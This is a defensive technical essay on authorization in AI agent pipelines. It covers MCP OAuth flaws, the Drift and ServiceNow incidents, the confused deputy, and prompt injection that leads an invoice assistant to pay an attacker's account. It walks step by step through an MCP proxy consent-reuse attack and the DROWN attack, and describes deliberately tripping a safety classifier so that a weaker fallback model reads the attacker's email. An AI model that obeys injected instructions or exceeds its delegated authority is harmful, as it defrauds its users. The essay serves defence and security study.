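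RFC 9207 lets A put its own name in the response, in a field called `iss`. The client records the expected issuer's name before the login starts, then compares it with `iss` character by character. Here the client recorded M but received A, so it discards the code. This is transcript binding, which the TLS repair also used.

Model Context Protocol's release post says the change closes the mix-up hole, which slightly overstates the fix. Authorization servers *should* include `iss` but don't yet have to. If A leaves it out, the client checks whether the metadata of the authorization server it has on record says that server sends `iss`. The server on record is M, and the attacker writes M's metadata and will leave that statement out, so the client proceeds. The protection therefore depends on the honest server sending its name in `iss`. A future revision of the protocol is expected to make this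 compulsory.

### How many servers follow the rules

Most remote MCP servers don't use OAuth, so they have no audience to check in the way the rules describe. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers through two security search engines. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29.00% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database with more than 5,000 records.

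The share of servers with OAuth varies widely between samples. *Exposed by Design* found it on only 34 of the 414 servers it audited (8.2%). By contrast, no Smithery-hosted servers allowed unauthenticated access, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* attributes this to the platform's defaults rather than to more careful operators. That seems plausible, although the 35% appears to represent only seven servers.

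Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a new client with any return address. An attacker could register his own address, persuade a user to approve the login, and receive the authorization code. The 119 servers are not a random sample. The team tested only servers that let clients register automatically, and it had to leave out 316 because of strict enterprise access controls. Those 316 may well be better defended.

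Of the same 119 servers, 81 also acted as clients of another service. Each of these needs a second token for its upstream calls, but a developer might be tempted to pass the first one through instead.

None of this shows how many servers check the audience. Zhou and colleagues looked for nine kinds of flaw, and a missing audience check was not one of them. It is also hard to detect from outside, because the tester needs a genuine token for one service and must try it at another that trusts the same issuer. If only servers with OAuth can check the audience, their data suggest that at most about 30% of the servers in their sample do so.

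Two other surveys give indirect evidence. Dreyer (2026), in *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, reports that 94% of 41,924 servers failed at least one compliance check, and that 67% failed on the metadata document a client needs to find the right authorization server. Many of the failures involved problems such as badly described tool inputs. Dreyer's company, Arcade, sells authorization for agent tools. Perhaps most usefully, he notes that in April 2026 the official test suite's OAuth tests covered only clients, so a server could pass the suite without a test of its audience check.

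*EMA readiness*, a small self-published scan, found that none of the five vendors whose metadata it could read advertised support for resource indicators. A vendor can support them without advertising it, so this is weak evidence about actual use.

### The Drift token theft

Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. These companies connect it to other systems, such as the Salesforce database where they keep their sales records, and Drift stores an OAuth token for each connection.

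Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of the security firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used these tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. In Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they think the main aim was to find more credentials. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. On 9 August, the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen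 said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. In a public notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that it did not mention any theft. Google published its warning six days later.

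On these accounts, the intruder stole separate tokens for customers' integrations and used them at the services those integrations connected to. The case therefore did not involve key sharing, though people often cite it as a warning about shared tokens. Salesforce could have checked the audience of every request and found nothing wrong. The customers' tokens were stored in the same place, so the theft affected them much as if Drift had used one secret for everybody. But the remedy is different and lies in how the vendor stores tokens, how long they last, and whether a thief can use one from another machine.

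Because the intruder used a genuine token, the logs recorded the intruder's queries under Drift's name. To separate them from Drift's own queries, Larsen and colleagues told customers to look for particular IP addresses and user-agent strings. Salesloft said that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses. A Salesforce customer that had accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would probably have blocked the theft.

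Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens by replacing its own centrally managed keys, but customers who had connected Drift to another product with an API key had to revoke the key in that product themselves.

### The ServiceNow virtual-agent flaw

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. Its Virtual Agent API lets outside programs talk to a company's chatbot, which can pass requests to AI agents. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker with no credentials could impersonate an employee in these conversations with only that person's email address. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reports that the attacker could also trigger agent actions in the employee's name, even if the employee was an administrator.

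Aaron Costello of AppOmni reported the flaw in October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and sent the patch to customers who run their own, according to RedGem, which found no evidence of exploitation. eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* reports that ServiceNow did not notify customers more widely until January. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), dates from 12 January and lists the Virtual Agent API and Now Assist AI Agents as the affected products.

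AppOmni's description of this flaw suggests a shared key. It describes a secret that was identical for every ServiceNow customer, combined with a procedure that linked an outside caller to an employee's account based on an email address. GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-12420*, classifies the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which doesn't suggest a shared key.

If that is right, the shared key was one of two flaws. A secret learned from one installation worked at any other, and the email rule let the caller choose whom to impersonate. With separate secrets, an attacker would have needed to obtain one for each target company, but could still have used it to impersonate anyone on its staff. Requiring proper proof of identity would have prevented the impersonation even with a shared secret.

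An audience check would not have fixed the second fault either, because the request was meant for the system that received it. That system lacked evidence about the person. The company's log would also have misleadingly attributed the agent's actions to the employee.

### Tokens for the next service, and tokens tied to a key

The user's token works only at the payment server, and passthrough is banned, so the payment server needs another token to call the bank on the user's behalf. Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, is a standard way to get one. The payment server sends the user's token to an authorization server and requests a new token with the bank as its audience. The new token can identify both the user and the payment server acting for them, so the bank's log can show both, which it could not do with a service account.

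Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token permits less than the old one. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) rates the standard's support for narrowing permissions as partial and finds nothing in it about revocation. The authorization server also needs a reason to trust the service making the request, which is harder to arrange when the next agent belongs to another firm, as the bookkeeping agent does. Unless another mechanism ties the new token to its holder, anyone who copies it can still use it.

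Sender-constrained tokens prevent someone who copies a token from a log from using it without the client's private key. Under RFC 9449, the client creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the client sends a proof, signed with the private key, that contains the request's URL and HTTP method. The service checks that the key used for the proof matches the fingerprint in the token.

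This would have made the Drift tokens harder to use, but possibly not by much, because the intruder was inside the environment that held the tokens and the private key might have been there too. Dantuluri and Sundi found the same limit in their tests, where a stolen token worked as soon as the attacker could also present the victim's machine identity.

Another option is to keep tokens away from clients. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway that stores each user's OAuth token and gives the client only a random session handle, so the client has no token to leak. The MCP servers behind the gateway all use the same code to check signature, audience and expiry, which gives each developer much less opportunity to get the checks wrong. But a thief could use a stolen handle at the gateway, and the gateway holds a large collection of other people's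 tokens, as Drift did.

Dantuluri and Sundi combined narrowing, short lifetimes and sender binding in a small program that stands between agents and tools. They simulated 2,000 delegations, assuming that an attacker controlled one sub-agent. With an ordinary bearer token, that sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment, compared with 1.5 on average with the new program. The authors work for a company that sells this kind of control, and they built the insecure baseline themselves by giving every agent the same broad credential. The result follows largely from that design, but it fairly illustrates how much access a broad token grants.

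They also report that their program blocks attempts to turn an agent's legitimate authority against its user when the attacker wants something outside the delegated task. But the stranger's email is a request for the invoice assistant to pay an invoice, which is the assistant's job.

A narrower token could help here too. If it permitted payments only to account numbers already on file, a payment to the stranger's new account would fail. But an ordinary payment scope doesn't include a list of permitted accounts, so somebody has to set that limit before the model reads the mail, and has to handle real suppliers who change banks.

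With that ordinary scope, the fraudulent payment still goes through, even if the assistant signs the request with its own key and the exchanged token correctly identifies the payment server to the bank as acting for the user. A correctly bound token shows who may make the call, but not whether the user's request or the stranger's email prompted it.

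## The confused deputy: misuse of an agent's delegated authority

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for a party not entitled to that use. The stranger who wrote to the invoice assistant never holds a credential. He supplies only an account number, and the assistant pays with its own valid token. The term comes from an incident in about 1977, when a compiler overwrote a company's billing records.

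### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he describes as nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. To learn which language features people used, Tymshare's engineers made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

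SYSX also contained BILL, the file of billing records. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. A rule against BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

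The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler the license. In effect, the code had relied on the environmental assumption that the compiler could open only files its caller could open. The license broke that assumption without any change to the code.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using. Let C be the set of files the customer may write and H the set that the license covers. The operating system let the compiler open a file f whenever

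f ∈ C ∪ H

Writing debugging output should have required f ∈ C, and writing statistics should have required f ∈ H. But the request to open a file looked the same in both cases.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. The compiler could then open the debugging file using only the customer's authority, so a request for BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

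### Ambient authority and capabilities

Authority is ambient when a system applies it automatically to whatever resource a program names. When the compiler named the billing file, the system applied the compiler's license automatically, so anyone who could influence the name could use the license. GNU's *Confused Deputy* describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating designation from authorization. At Tymshare, one mechanism determined which file the compiler would write to, and another determined whether it was allowed to.

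Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for STAT. A customer who wants debugging output passes in a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler writes its statistics through the first capability and its debugging output through the second, and never handles a file name. A customer without permission to write to BILL has no capability for it, so he cannot pass one to the compiler.

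Hardy reports that capability systems were smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He worked for Key Logic, which had built a capability system, so this is not a neutral comparison. He also warns that in some systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions, the drawbacks of both outweighed the gains.

The invoice assistant has ambient authority too. The model writes an account number into a tool call, and the host attaches a token that works for any account. Anyone whose text can influence the number can therefore use the token.

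### Privilege mismatch and source mismatch

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the compiler case into a formal definition. A privilege p is an operation on a resource, such as writing to BILL. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U and a deputy D such that:

1. U does not hold p.
2. D holds p.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises p.

Taken literally, these conditions also describe the compiler's normal work. A customer can't write to STAT, but the compiler can, and it does so because the customer ran it. Gallo therefore counts a case only if the request designates the target and the requester was not entitled to cause the action. The customer in the story names BILL but doesn't choose STAT, so the write to STAT no longer counts. The refinement also excludes a payment gateway that moves money for a user who can't move it herself but is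 entitled to cause the payment.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the confused deputy for agents in much the same way. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers.

A clerk who is allowed to enter invoices but not pay them might ask the invoice assistant to pay one. If the payment server acts through a service account with full payment rights, the payment goes through. This is a privilege mismatch, because the deputy uses a privilege that the clerk lacks. The remedy is to check the clerk's own permissions, for example by having the assistant call the payment server with a token that carries only her rights.

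In the stranger's email example, by contrast, the user is a finance manager who is allowed to pay suppliers and asks the assistant to do so. She holds p, so the first condition fails and there is no confused deputy under the definition, even though the assistant pays the stranger. We call this a source mismatch, meaning that the user holds the privilege but the instruction that determined its use came from someone else's text.

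If we treat the stranger as U, the definition fits his case, but it also fits legitimate payments. He lacks p, and his email can count as a request. The real suppliers also lack p, and their invoices also lead the assistant to pay them.

| Payment | With the user as U | With the author of the text as U |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk without payment rights asks for one | Confused deputy | Confused deputy |
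| A manager asks, and a stranger's email supplies the account | Nothing wrong | Confused deputy |
| A manager asks, and a real supplier's invoice supplies the account | Nothing wrong | Confused deputy, wrongly |

The result in the third row is correct only if someone has already recorded that this supplier is allowed to trigger payments to this account. The user's permissions and the identity of the text's author don't provide that information.

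Siu and colleagues try to separate the second row from the third by combining two tests. They count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. A recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F doesn't count when a cooking assistant follows it, because baking is what the user wanted.

Another of their examples is a problem for this approach. A recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant orders the ingredients with that card. They call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card, but they accept that the purchase serves her objective. Their formula for a secure action allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, so the purchase they call a violation counts as secure under the formula.

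The fraudulent invoice is another example of this gap. Paying an invoice fits the request to pay this month's suppliers, unless the bank account belongs to a stranger. The agent may have no reliable evidence in its context window about who owns the account.

Any test of the source also requires knowing which passage the model acted on. Siu and colleagues include an idealised function in their framework that identifies this passage. In practice, someone has to infer the passage from the workings of a neural network, and they claim only that real defences approximate the function.

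Gallo proposes to follow authority instead of text. When a user makes a request, she selects a set of privileges C₀ from those she holds. Each later step must show that the previous step caused it, and it may pass on only what it received:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ

No step can then use a privilege that was missing at the start. If C₀ contains only permission to summarize a document, an instruction hidden in the document can't produce a valid deletion. This rules out a privilege mismatch over any number of steps, provided the evidence linking the steps is sound. Gallo leaves open how to build that evidence. He also notes that a manipulated program might present an action caused by a request as one it started itself, which would put the action outside the chain.

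For a source mismatch, whether an action is a valid continuation depends on how narrow C₀ is. If the manager's request includes permission to pay any account, paying the stranger is a valid continuation of it.

### An MCP proxy that reuses consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy" for a flaw in MCP proxy servers, which pass requests on to another company's API. The flaw can occur without a language model.

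Suppose the payment server is a proxy for the bank. It is open to attack under four conditions. It uses one fixed client identifier at the bank's authorization server, whichever assistant is calling. It lets new MCP clients register themselves. The bank's authorization server remembers a user's consent in a browser cookie. And the payment server sends users on to the bank without first asking them about the particular client. The attack then goes as follows:

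1. The user connects her assistant. The bank's consent screen asks whether the payment server may act for her, and she approves. The bank's authorization server sets a cookie that records her consent for the payment server's client identifier.
2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the payment server and gives a return address that he controls.
3. He sends the user a link that starts a login for his client. When she clicks, her browser goes to the bank's authorization server with the cookie. The server finds the same client identifier as before and skips the consent screen.
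4. The bank's authorization server returns an authorization code to the payment server, which exchanges it for a bank token. As Model Context Protocol's diagram of the attack shows, the payment server then issues a second code, for access to itself, and sends this one to the attacker's return address.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for a token at the payment server. He can now use the bank's API as the user.

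The user consented to the payment server, and the bank's authorization server recorded that correctly. But the authorization server had no separate identifier for the attacker's client, so it could not prompt the user to approve that client. This is a privilege mismatch, in which a client without consent sends a request that leads the payment server to use the consent the user gave to that server.

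To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's authorization rules require a proxy with a fixed client identifier to get the user's consent itself for every client that registers itself. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user to the bank. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions and the return address. The return address is probably the most useful of these, because an attacker can give his client a reassuring name but needs an address that he controls.

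A proxy normally gives the browser a random `state` value when a login starts and checks it when the browser returns. The Model Context Protocol also forbids the proxy from setting the cookie for this value before the user has approved the proxy's own consent page. Otherwise, an attacker could craft a request that passes the `state` check without the user's approval.

The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic client registration, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable to the attack. There may be many such proxies, since most of the servers Zhou and colleagues tested in detail let clients register automatically and also acted as clients of another service.

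The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has rules for the handles that replaced its sessions. A server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and it should tie each handle to the user it was created for. A payment server that ignored both rules could change one customer's batch of payments at another customer's request.

### A read-only task that ends in a payment

Consent for each client settles which programs may act for a user, but not what she has asked them to do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe how that second limit can get lost:

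1. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for an action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The agent hands this to a finance agent but does not pass on the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the action.
6. The service at the end confirms who is calling. It can't determine that a message in the inbox led the first agent beyond what the user had delegated.

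The path is a constructed example from a review of 89 sources, not a real incident. The fourth step is decisive. If the read-only limit had been passed on with the task, for example as a read-only token, the fifth step would have failed no matter how badly the email had misled the first agent. The user may well be allowed to make payments herself, but she delegated only reading in this task, so C₀ does not include the payment. A2A does not specify the scope of a delegation, so the agents have no standard way to pass the limit on.

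The invoice assistant can go wrong without the fourth step. Its user asked it to make payments, so there is no read-only limit to lose, and the stranger's text only has to influence which account the assistant pays.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from and where it may go. The inbox belongs in both, because the agent has permission to read it and it is a source of text that nobody has vouched for. Authorization decisions should be based on both records together. In the sixth step, the service has at most part of the first record.

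One of the three differences they list from the operating-system case is that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and are probabilistic. Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten BILL every time, so a single test with that file name would have exposed the flaw, but a single test of an agent might miss a similar one.

Authority in an agent pipeline is also spread across users, operators, host software, sub-agents and services. Tymshare ran its own operating system and could add a system call to it, although even that led to further changes. In a pipeline, the companies behind the assistant, the payment server and the bookkeeping agent would have to agree on an equivalent mechanism.

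Finally, the hostile request reaches the agent as content. At Tymshare, the customer typed BILL where the compiler expected a file name, so it was at least clear which input determined the file. In the agent's case, the stranger's account number is inside a document that the user asked the agent to read.

### An audit of three agent frameworks

Most developers get the code between a model and its tools from a framework. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three frameworks in June 2026: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He asked whether each framework checks the actual argument values in a model's tool call against fixed rules before running the call, and refuses the call if the check fails.

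He read fixed snapshots of the public code so that others could repeat the audit. These were commit 00ad96c of LangChain, bdb323e of LangGraph, version 0.14.23 of LlamaIndex (commit 520aa4e), and commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 of the Stripe toolkit. None of the three frameworks makes such a check by default.

All of them do limit which tools an agent can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. "Capability" has a different meaning here from Hardy's, because a gated tool still accepts any account number. LangChain looks up the tool by name, generally checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks to observe a call, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on the limits of the developer's API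 key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and other payment details the model chooses.

A type check doesn't help with any of this, because the stranger's account number is a perfectly well-formed account number.

To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a small merchant system with simulated payments and gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried it out, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program he wrote that sits between the model and the tools. ScopeGate refused it because the account wasn't on the list of verified accounts.

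ScopeGate takes each call through five stages:

1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: every restricted argument must have a value that the policy allows.
3. Money: the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: if the policy demands it, the call must come with a key that prevents the same action from running twice. This key comes from trusted software, not from the model.
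5. Default deny: only a call that passes every stage goes through, and any error counts as a refusal.

The policy must not come from any model's output, directly or indirectly. Otherwise the email that changes the account in the call could also change the list that ScopeGate checks the account against.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways around the check, including altered spellings, invisible characters, wrong data types and odd amounts, and none succeeded. He then let a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds and gave it the reason for each refusal. All 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts failed. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless, and ScopeGate allowed the two harmless ones.

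These zeros are stronger evidence about the quality of the code than about the idea. Only a programming error could let through an account that isn't on the list. The prepared tests did find an error in an earlier version, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount because a simple check for whether NaN exceeds the ceiling returns false.

The evidence has limits. One person built the tool, wrote the tests and ran them. The payments were simulated, and the tool call in the framework demonstration was written in advance, so the demonstration didn't test whether a model could be tricked into making it. Real models did attempt unauthorized calls in separate simulated payment runs and in a comparison of 27 models. The audit covers only public code, so it can't rule out extra checks inside Stripe's remote service. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is far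 too few to estimate how often it would block payments to a real supplier who has changed banks.

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the frameworks, and that restraint seems right. LangChain's developers can't know which accounts a company trusts, so the company has to supply the list. But the developers could add a place for the check and have the framework refuse calls until someone has filled it in.

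ScopeGate would stop the payment to the stranger's new account, but not an overpayment that a verified supplier's email persuades the assistant to make, as long as the amount stays under the ceiling. It also doesn't check who is asking. In the published algorithm, the check uses only the idempotency key from a call's context, so the clerk and the manager get the same result unless the operator loads a separate policy for each.

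### When the model chooses the capability

A list of verified accounts still relies on checking names. Capabilities would remove the names, so the model could not even specify a payment to the stranger. Surapani and colleagues write that under a strict capability discipline, untrusted content cannot borrow unrelated authority and the confused deputy cannot arise. They found no framework in the work they reviewed that enforces such a discipline from the user through to the tool.

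Their claim holds for authority unrelated to the task but is weaker for authority the task needs. In Hardy's solution, a programmer decided once that statistics go through one capability and debugging output through the other, and no customer could change that. An agent's model makes this choice each time, after reading the mail, so the mail can influence it.

Tymshare's system call for choosing an authority would work even worse for an agent. A host could require the model to state, with every tool call, whether it is acting for the user or for the author of a document. Because the model would generate that statement, an email that can change the account number could change the statement too.

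Capabilities guarantee an upper bound on what an email can make the model do. Let K be the set of actions for which the model holds capabilities. An email can't cause any action outside K, even if it controls the model completely. With an ordinary payment token, K includes payments to every account, in any amount up to the bank's limit. Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for "the email API" is hardly better. Issuing one capability per approved supplier excludes payments to a stranger from K, but still allows payments to an approved supplier who is dishonest. With a single-use capability for each approved invoice, at its exact amount, the worst an email can do is make the assistant pay a bill early or not at all.

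By then somebody else has matched the invoices to the orders and approved the amounts, which was most of the work the company wanted to hand over to the model. If the model instead requests the capabilities itself after reading the invoices, the stranger's email can influence what it requests. Surapani and colleagues raise this worry about PAuth, a system that derives narrow permissions from the wording of a task, because a manipulated prompt may lead to requests for more than the user intended.

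For payments, the solution is fairly clear, because most companies already have a purchasing system that records what they owe and to whom. That system can issue the capabilities without reading any mail, and the model can still find invoices and report discrepancies. A person must still approve new suppliers and changed accounts, but companies that take invoice fraud seriously presumably did this before they had an assistant.

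Other tasks have no such record to draw on. An assistant that answers mail, for example, has to write to people nobody has approved. A capability design could give it, with each incoming message, a capability to reply only to that sender. The sender then couldn't make the assistant write to anyone else, but could still ask it to include the contents of another message in its reply. The assistant would legitimately hold both the capability to read that message and the capability to send the reply.

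## No weaker peer: fallback models and old endpoints

The third assumption, that no weaker legacy peer is reachable, fails when the operations team adds a cheaper model for busy periods and leaves the old payment endpoint running for one customer. Many web servers had a similar weakness in 2016, when the DROWN attack used a 1990s protocol to read traffic protected by modern TLS.

### An old server with the same key

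Netscape designed SSLv2, an ancestor of TLS, in the 1990s, and researchers soon broke it. Two of them, Wagner and Schneier, wrote in 1996 that their attacks would no longer matter once servers stopped accepting SSLv2. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) found that 17% of HTTPS servers still accepted it. Most modern browsers couldn't use SSLv2, so leaving it switched on seemed harmless.

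In the connections that DROWN breaks, the browser picks a random secret, encrypts it with the server's public RSA key and sends it. Anyone who recovers the secret can decrypt the connection. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections, of which he can expect to decrypt one.
2. He alters the encrypted secrets until one becomes a valid SSLv2 message. To test each version, he sends it to any server that supports SSLv2 and has the same RSA key.
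3. That server decrypts the message and immediately replies, using a key derived from the result. In a deliberately weakened mode left over from old export regulations, only five bytes of this key are secret, so he can try every possibility.
4. A valid message reveals part of the altered secret. After many more alterations he knows all of it, works back to the original and decrypts the recorded connection.

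The attack takes about 40,000 SSLv2 connections. Aviram and colleagues carried it out in under eight hours with $440 of rented computing. The browser never used SSLv2, and the attacker did not learn the private key.

Attacks of this type date from 1998, and servers already had a defence against them. A server that decrypts a malformed message continues with a random secret, so the attacker can't tell whether the message was valid. This defence depends on the server waiting for the client to prove that it knows the secret, as a TLS server does. An SSLv2 server replies before the client has proved this, so the attacker can send the same message twice and check whether both replies use the same key, which happens only if the message was valid.

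17% of HTTPS servers supported SSLv2, but 33% were vulnerable because many shared a key with another service that supported it. Nearly half of the vulnerable servers, about 5.5 million, did not offer SSLv2 on their own web port. An administrator who tested only that port would have found only modern TLS. The gap was wider among mail servers on port 465, where 8% supported SSLv2 and 40% were vulnerable.

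The security of a shared key k is therefore that of its weakest reachable holder:

security(k) = min { security(h) : h holds k and the attacker can reach h }

Duo (2016), a security company, advised anyone who still needed SSLv2 for old devices to use a separate private key for it. This limits what a passive eavesdropper can decrypt. It doesn't fully stop an attacker who can interfere with the connection, because certificates aren't tied to a protocol version and the attacker can exploit any certificate with a matching name.

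### How a request reaches a fallback model

A pipeline may switch models because the preferred one is down, has reached its rate limit, costs too much for the task, or has a safety classifier that blocks the request.

The operator usually has to arrange the first three. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use Claude models, states that rate limit, overload and server errors go back to the caller unchanged. For another model to take over, the host or a gateway between the host and the model provider has to send it the request. A cost rule picks the cheaper model before the request runs, and an attacker may be able to influence that choice.

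Anthropic's automatic fallback handles only the fourth case. Its more capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, have classifiers that screen for requests about offensive hacking, dangerous biology and a few other subjects. If a developer has turned fallback on, the API can rerun a declined request on the model Anthropic recommends for that subject, or on up to three models the developer has named. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, and Fable 5 currently falls back to Opus 5 for biology and to the older Opus 4.8 for hacking. The idea is that a less capable model can answer such questions with less risk.

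Text from outside can cause the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and content from connected services. The stranger who writes to the invoice assistant could therefore add a passage about malware to his email, hoping to have a different model read the rest. He might fail, because the fallback has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

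If he succeeds, the effect lasts beyond that email. The apps stay on the fallback for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. For about an hour, the API keeps a record of which model answered and sends later requests in the conversation straight to that model.

The apps show a notice when the model changes, but an unattended agent may have nobody there to see it. Its operator can also miss the switch because the API returns a refusal as a successful response, so monitoring that counts errors won't detect it. Anthropic advises developers to log refusals and fallbacks separately.

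### What the fallback inherits

The fallback receives nearly everything that made the first model worth attacking.

| Item | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, including untrusted mail | Yes | The API runs the same request |
| The tools | Yes | Their descriptions are part of the request |
| The access tokens | In effect | The host attaches them to tool calls from either model |
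| The first model's private reasoning | Often not | The API drops reasoning that the fallback can't read |
| Resistance to prompt injection | No | It depends on each model's training and safeguards |
| Refusal behaviour | No | Anthropic sets safeguards for each model separately |
| The tests behind the approval | No | They apply only to the models that the team tested |

The lost reasoning could matter. Suppose the first model's reasoning flags a supplier's new bank account in an email as suspicious, but the model hasn't yet told the user. If the pipeline then switches models, the fallback receives the same email without that reasoning.

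An obvious precaution is to remove the payment tool from the fallback. Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't allow this, because developers can change the output limit and a few other settings for each fallback model, but not the tools. A developer who writes the retry by hand can remove the tool, but may pay more. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a credit that spares customers from paying twice to store the same conversation, but Anthropic requires the retry to match the original request exactly, so a retry without the tool wouldn't qualify.

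The host can instead check each response after the model has answered. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the host can refuse payment calls from any model the company hasn't approved for payments. This check doesn't depend on the email's contents. The host also has to apply it to sub-agents, because fallback settings don't carry over to model calls made inside a tool.

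Inspect, the testing framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run a model together with its fallbacks. But the fallback answers only after a classifier declines a request, and a test set of ordinary invoice emails may never cause that to happen. So the team also has to run the tests with the fallback as the main model.

### How much weaker the fallback is

Besides auditing agent frameworks, Mellafe Zuvic reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when injected text presented it as part of the user's task. The mean attack success rate was 0.603 for the 12 low-cost models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. The comparison gives no confidence interval for the difference, and both groups include models with unusually high rates. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, both in the low-cost group, attempted the action every time, while the flagship Gemini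 3.1 Pro Preview never did. These rates count attempts rather than breaches because the sandbox blocked real harm.

Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that any company uses the low-cost models as fallbacks, but they are cheap enough for heavy traffic and the sort of model an operator would choose for busy periods. In a separate simulation of a payment agent, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each tried to make an unauthorized payout in all ten trials. The request was disguised as a routine finance update, much like the stranger's email.

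Crude tests can miss this weakness. In another set of trials, Gemma 3 12B never followed blunt injections but followed 57% of the injections that presented the same action as necessary for the task. Mistral Large's rate rose from about 3% to 46%. These trials used one author's scenarios with a single exchange each, so the exact figures may not carry over to longer tasks.

None of this compares a primary model with its own fallback. The June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes much closer. Anthropic says the two share a core model, and it tested Mythos 5 alongside Opus 4.8, which was then the only fallback its API supported for Fable 5. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering.

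| Setting | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.41% | 2.09% |
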